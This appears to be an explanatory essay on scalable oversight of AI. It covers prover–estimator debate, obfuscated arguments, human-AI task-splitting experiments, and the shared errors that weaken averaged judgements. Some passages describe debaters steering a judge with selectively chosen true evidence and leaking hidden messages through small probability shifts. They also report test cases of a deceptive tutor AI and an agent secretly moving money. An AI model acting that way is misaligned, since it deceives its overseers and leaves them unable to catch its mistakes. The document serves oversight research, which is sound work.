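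They trace this to two ways of knowing things, reasoning step by step and learning patterns from data. An experienced hydrologist may be right to be 90% confident that a well will turn salty, yet be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Any argument the hydrologist does write won't follow the reasons for that confidence, so the hydrologist may not notice a mistake in it.

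*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that debate still needs.

### Asking how likely each part is

Prover–estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. It works like this:

1. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into parts.
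2. The other AI, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, and how the parts depend on each other.
3. The prover picks a part whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. That part becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

In each round the prover earns

ρ⁻ᵏ × s × (m − p).

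Here p is the probability the estimator assigned to the current claim. The judge's system randomly draws a true-or-false answer for each part using the estimator's probabilities, and m is 1 if those answers support the claim and 0 if they don't. The prover sets s to +1 to mark p as too low, −1 to mark it as too high, and 0 to mark it as about right. The number of rounds left is k, and ρ makes later rounds count for more. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces m. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if the estimator agrees with its original claim.

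Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten parts, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can say that each part is 90% likely to be true but that exactly one must be false, so the conclusion fails. The prover gains only if it can show where these probabilities are wrong. Any part it picks will be true nine times in ten, as the estimator said, so on average it gains nothing. In ordinary debate, the estimator would have to name the false part.

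The same tactic also works against an honest prover. Suppose all ten parts are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. The estimator can still give each part a 90% chance of being true and claim that exactly one is false. Its verdict on the conclusion is then completely wrong, but the honest prover can show only that its estimate for each part is off by 10 percentage points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need an assumption they call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

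Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

For an argument that needs all ten parts, ρ is 10. For a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4 however many studies there are, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to bring support down to half. The mayor's AI might find a stable argument by showing that wells turned salty in 40 of 60 similar towns, instead of tracing the salt through a chain of necessary steps.

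If stability holds and the prover knows the answers to its own subquestions, an honest prover can always earn at least a certain reward. Without stability, a dishonest prover still can't gain on average, so the protocol rejects some true claims but shouldn't reward false ones. But the theorem is about averages over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer for the flood defences, which the city will build only once.

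The savings also depend on ρ. The AIs need roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal, where d is the number of rounds. If every step of a 1,024-step argument is necessary and the AIs halve it ten times, ρ is 2 and ρᵈ is 1,024, which is no better than checking steps at random.

The estimator could also require a lot of computation. Each extra part in a round multiplies the bound on its computation by about eight, so a claim can have only a few parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough estimator exists, but their construction can't be carried out because it needs the true answers. Developers would have to find an estimator through training.

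*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, proves that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but it does not establish how often such evidence is available. For example, forecasts for 40 towns from the same groundwater software would be closer to one piece of independent evidence than to 40.

In the discussion under that account, Barnes praises the mathematics but doesn't think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, not finding a way to reject both, and says the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. Barnes also read the stability assumption as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. A 2026 revision corrected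 an error in the main theorem caused by the paper's definition of stability. The corrected definition does allow such arguments, but the protocol then saves little, as the example with 1,024 steps shows.

Barnes sees two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find several independent lines of evidence. The people in the physics debates may not have tried hard enough to find them. Researchers may also find a protocol that recognises when the debaters would have known where a flaw was. Barnes adds that even such a protocol wouldn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a model may know things that no argument people can understand would support.

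An early attempt to train models this way failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used small Llama models to debate questions about long passages, with larger models as judges. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou say this doesn't refute the theory. Their debates were short, their models were weak, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

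### Winning honestly and still steering the judge

Even if these problems were solved and the mayor always reached the right verdict, the winning AI could still choose which true things to tell her. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of an AI that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win with evidence that suggests poor maintenance, even when other evidence would have shown just as well that the bridge is unsafe.

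They studied this in a version of debate where one AI reports a probability at each step and the other can object if the figure looks wrong. Both estimate the probabilities from samples, so small differences between their figures are normal. The first AI can therefore shift each report slightly, in a direction that depends on the hidden message. If each shift is small enough, the opponent has no good reason to object and the first AI's chance of winning barely changes. But the shifts add up, and the information the debate reveals about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to TΔ², where T is the number of steps and Δ is the size of each shift, until it levels off.

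Holland and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the opponent also object to a steady drift across many steps. Checking a window of 100 steps catches shifts about a tenth the size of those caught by checking one step at a time, though the judge has more to audit. This addresses a constant push in one direction, but not every way an AI could select true evidence. Holland and colleagues also measured how much information the debate contained, not whether a person's opinions changed.

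An AI could use the same freedom in the flood debate. It might prove that the embankment will ruin the eastern wells, mainly by citing how much water the eastern farmers pump. The mayor would reach the right conclusion about the wells. But when the AI later asked her whether the city should pay for the farmers' piped water, she might already think they had brought the trouble on themselves. The debate didn't cover who should pay, so the opponent would have had no reason to mention that the city's hotels pump just as much.

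Breaking the question into parts gives the AI more choices of this kind, because it chooses the parts and their order. An opponent could help by challenging the breakdown itself, for instance by asking why it has a branch for farm wells but none for hotels. The mayor would need to give the opponent points for such challenges even when each of the AI's claims was true.

### When the AI knows more because it has seen more

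The complexity results assume that an AI's advantage over its judge is much greater computing power. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think the advantage is more likely to be facts the AI has learned about the world. They point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This looks computationally intractable, but AlphaFold probably succeeds because it has learned what natural proteins tend to be like.

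The flood AI's knowledge is probably of this kind too. If it forecasts that 40,000 people will settle behind the wall, it is likely drawing on what it learned from many other towns rather than on a long calculation that someone could divide into steps. An opponent could check those towns' records or show that this city differs from them, but it couldn't trace the forecast to a single step that the mayor could confirm or reject.

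Lechner and colleagues also ask what AIs learn from debating in front of a judge whose standards they don't know at the start. The AIs never find out the true answer, only whether the judge accepted the argument. Suppose the best learner would make d mistakes in total with a perfect judge. If the judge gets k debates wrong, then on some problems every learner will make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10 and k is 50, that could mean hundreds of mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 50 wrong labels would add little more than 50 mistakes.

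Lechner and colleagues constructed these examples to prove that the worst case can occur, and some problems are less fragile. They also proved that some learning method makes at most about 16 × d × k mistakes on average.

Their other main result is a reason to doubt that the AIs should be opponents. In one artificial problem, opposed debaters could be wrong in half of all rounds forever, while cooperating ones made at most one mistake. The cooperating debaters both want to find the right answer, though, and researchers don't yet know how to ensure that real AIs do. Irving and colleagues had already considered rewarding both AIs for honesty, but worried that the AIs would agree on a lie the judge couldn't detect.

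The mayor's errors may also be systematic, which is worse than an occasional bad verdict. Her false belief about floods would make her misjudge every debate that depends on how salt moves, and the AIs would learn to base their arguments on it. In the discussion of prover–estimator debate, Irving accepts that a systematic human bias can make the answer unsafe even if the debate works perfectly. It would be better for the AIs to end the debate on a question she can answer by looking, such as whether the earth from a borehole is clay or sand.

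## Experiments with people judging divided tasks

Researchers have been testing for years whether the answers to small questions can add up to a sound judgement. The results depend a good deal on who divides the task into those questions.

In an early experiment with novels, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, a large language model, to summarise short sections of a book and then summarise those summaries until one covered the whole plot (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). Raters could use the summaries of the smaller parts to judge the result quickly without having read the book. About 5% of the summaries were as good as ones written by people. But if the summary of chapter three leaves out a poisoning, a rater who has only the summaries won't notice that the final one omits it too.

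Cotra, one of the researchers who introduced ELK, proposed testing such methods with an approach called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which an AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people use the AI to do the task as well as they can, and the experts only score the results at the end. This puts the ordinary people in the mayor's position, but with experts who can check their answers.

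*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first version of the experiment, which used answer keys instead of experts to check answers. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

| | Specialised exam questions | Long stories, five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
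| People using the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants often divided the tasks themselves. On the exam questions, they found it useful to ask the assistant for definitions and facts before asking for an answer, or to ask about each option in a new chat so that one reply couldn't influence the next.

Participants had an easier task than the mayor because they saw the correct answer after each question and could learn when to trust the assistant. Even so, when a group's combined confidence in an exam answer reached 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best participant in each of the two groups of five, because both had beaten the AI without help.

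### When the AI does the splitting

The mayor would probably let the AI divide the task. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources and had 420 people answer them without help. With one very easy source left out, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

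They then took 191 questions on which the model was least confident and gave people the parts:

1. GPT-5-mini splits the question into subtasks, about nine on average, answers each one and states its confidence.
2. A person sees all of this and must answer any subtask on which the model's confidence is below 0.8. That was about one subtask in five.
3. GPT-5-mini combines the answers into a final one.

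So people judged some of the parts, but the model decided what the parts were, which ones needed a person, and how they fitted together. Xu and colleagues used some of the 191 questions to tune their methods and scored the other 122. These are the numbers answered correctly, taking the majority answer where several people responded:

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | With splitting | AI alone |
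|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up and combine (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Spotting a deceptive AI (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

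Splitting raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. Those are gains of two, four and two questions, so they could easily be luck. The FACTS Search questions do look well suited to splitting, since a person can look up each fact separately. The gain on QuALITY's long stories is weak evidence about human judgement, because the model sent people only 0.5% of those subtasks and the score was the same as the AI's own.

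The deception results are the most worrying. People read a conversation or a log of an AI's actions and had to say whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Working alone they got 9 of 17 right, and with splitting they got none. (The paper's introduction puts the change at zero points, but its detailed results show falls of 57, 17 and 100 points on the three datasets.)

Xu and colleagues read the subtasks to find out why. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced fourteen subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, all of which it answered itself. The subtasks covered the subject matter, but none was about whether the AI was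 deceiving anyone.

Evaluating a flood plan could fail in the same way. An AI asked whether the embankment is good for the city might produce sensible subtasks about its height, its cost per metre and the storms it can withstand. The mayor could answer her share of them perfectly without anyone considering the wells.

The rule for involving people failed too. It sends them the subtasks on which the AI has low confidence, but on the deception questions the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On some of the science questions, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, so it asked people nothing, and it got the final answer wrong. Under this rule, the mayor would hear about the house buyers, because the AI has low confidence in its predictions about them, but not about a mistake in its groundwater model.

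Xu and colleagues also tried leaving the question whole and showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The accuracy of individual answers rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

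### Keeping the main question in view

A follow-up study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), tried to fix problems with how tasks were split. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash state the overall objective first and explain how each subtask served it. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety.

Accuracy on deception no longer collapsed. On SHADE-Arena, the dataset with the secret money transfer, individual accuracy was 56.0% without help and 68.6% with splitting. Across all the questions, the majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with splitting.

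But people became worse at catching the model's mistakes. On questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, unaided majorities were right 36.2% of the time, while majorities given the split version were right 21.8% of the time. People given the split version did better overall because they agreed with the model more often when it was right. Shi and colleagues collected the groups in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. For oversight, the overall gain doesn't make up for the missed mistakes, because a person who agrees with a mistaken AI adds confidence in its answer without correcting it.

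This probably happened because people had little left to judge. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks in advance, and people mostly reviewed its answers. In one case from another dataset, people had to choose the better of two chatbot replies. Three unaided raters all chose A, as had the user in the original conversation. The split version asked which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, with "Option B" already filled in for both. These subtasks looked like deliberation but only restated the model's preference, and all three raters who saw them chose B.

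Splitting a task can also mislead people when the model is right. One question was to name a Danish film director whose birth year fitted two clues. The model's final answer was correct, but raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three raters started from a different fact that the model had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director.

Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, or showing them evidence without a verdict. They cite *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an earlier fact-checking study in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its conclusion. The mayor, for example, would see the borehole core before the AI tells her it is clay.

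### Parts that need judgement, and mistakes they share

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises two further difficulties. The paper discusses AI systems that do alignment research and then help people decide whether the next AI is safe. As with the sea wall, people have to decide before they can see the consequences, and they may be unable to undo a mistake.

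The first difficulty is that some parts of a divided task still need judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether a different model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about that even when they accept every fact about the experiment. The mayor would have the same problem if the AI told her that wells had turned salty in 40 of 60 similar towns. She could check the count, but someone has to decide whether a town on sandy soil counts as similar to hers. They think splitting a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often that is true for the research they discuss.

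The other difficulty is combining the answers. Suppose ten AI-written papers each give some evidence that a new model is safe. Together they look convincing, but if they all assume the same theory of how models behave, a mistake in that theory could undermine all ten.

Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that every estimate shares. Suppose the mayor collects ten estimates of when salt will reach the eastern wells. Each has an error of its own, with a standard deviation of 7 years, and they also share an error of the same size because they all assume that the district will keep pumping water at today's rate. The standard deviation of the average is then

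√(shared² + own² / n) = √(7² + 7² / 10) ≈ 7.3 years.

With a thousand estimates, it would still be 7 years. If the mayor assumed the ten estimates were independent, she would calculate about 3.1 years.

Say the average is 35 years and she wants to know the chance that the salt arrives within 20. If the errors follow a normal distribution, she would put the chance at less than one in a million, when it is about one in fifty. This can happen even if every estimate is careful.

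(Shared errors are less harmful when a conclusion needs every part to be right. If ten necessary steps are each 90% likely to be right, independent errors leave a 35% chance that all ten are, while errors that always occur together leave 90%. The AI has to know which situation it is in.)

Shi and colleagues measured how far such errors overlap. They found a correlation of 0.60 between whether one AI model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and another (Gemini 3 Flash) answered correctly, and 0.41 between a model and a group of unaided people. If every pair of AIs had a correlation of 0.60, averaging the verdicts of even a very large number of them would reduce random error only about as much as averaging 1.7 independent verdicts. Unaided people are therefore a more useful check on an AI than another AI of similar accuracy, but they lose some of that advantage when they see the AI's answers first.

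The mayor could ask the AI to pick out a few decisive pieces of evidence, which would leave fewer hidden connections. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, she would then be trusting the AI to judge which pieces were decisive.

### A test for consequences nobody has seen

It is hard to say how far these results apply to long-run consequences, because every question in the experiments had a known answer. Shi and colleagues accepted a dataset only if at least 90% of its reference answers were correct, which rules out forecasts for 2086. Most participants were also members of the public who spent a few minutes on each question, whereas the mayor could take a month and consult a hydrologist. A stronger AI might split questions better, but its remaining mistakes would probably be harder to spot. Evidence from real use is lacking too. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*,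 Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

A fair test needs questions that resemble the mayor's but have answers the researchers can find out. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects whose results appeared after the AI's training data ends. For flood defences, researchers could look for old schemes whose effects on local wells are recorded in town files but were never published. Volunteers and the AI would see only what the council knew when it chose a scheme, and the researchers could score a twenty-year forecast immediately. The AI would still have an unfair advantage, because it has read about what happened to other towns in those twenty years. An invented city in a simulator would avoid this, but it could only have problems that the simulator's designers had thought of.

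The AI should divide the task, and in some cases the researchers should plant a serious flaw. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) does this with programming tasks, some of which contain a blatant or a silent defect. It separately measures how careful people think they have been, what they do to check the AI's work, and whether they deal with the defect. In the flood test, the flaw could be that the subtasks never mention drinking water, and the researchers would count how many volunteers ask about it. A good score would still overstate how well people catch flaws, since somebody can find a planted flaw, unlike those in the obfuscated arguments from the physics debates.

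Researchers should randomly assign volunteers to judge the plan unaided, to judge it whole with all the AI's facts, or to judge it in parts. Without the second group, researchers could credit splitting with gains that came from extra information, which accounted for most of the improvement in the experiment with approval screens. Each group also needs the same number of votes per question. Shi and colleagues found that, because of old data, their unaided group had about seven votes on some questions while the other groups had three. This made working alone look better than it was until they removed the extra votes.

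The most important result would be how often people are right when the AI is wrong. Volunteers should give probabilities, and some of the towns should share an aquifer, so the experiment can show whether people allow for mistakes that affect several answers at once. Nobody should tell the volunteers the right answers until the end.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI's accuracy on tasks that no single expert can do, using labels that only rule out a wrong answer. Suppose each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and experts rule out one of the wrong ones at random. If they rule out the AI's answer 10% of the time, the AI is wrong about 30% of the time. But an expert must still be able to recognise a wrong answer, and no expert can yet do that when the question is how many people will live behind the wall in sixty years.

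Researchers can also look for disagreement. Two AIs from different companies could each split the flood question, and two groups of residents could each judge one version. If one group concludes that the wells will stay fresh and the other that they won't, at least one must be wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both AIs might have left out the same thing.

The parts about values, such as whether the eastern district would accept piped water, will never have an answer key. Researchers could still check whether residents give the same answer when a different AI splits the question, and after they visit a town that lost its wells. If a resident accepts piped water in one version and refuses it in the other, the AI should not treat either answer as a settled preference.
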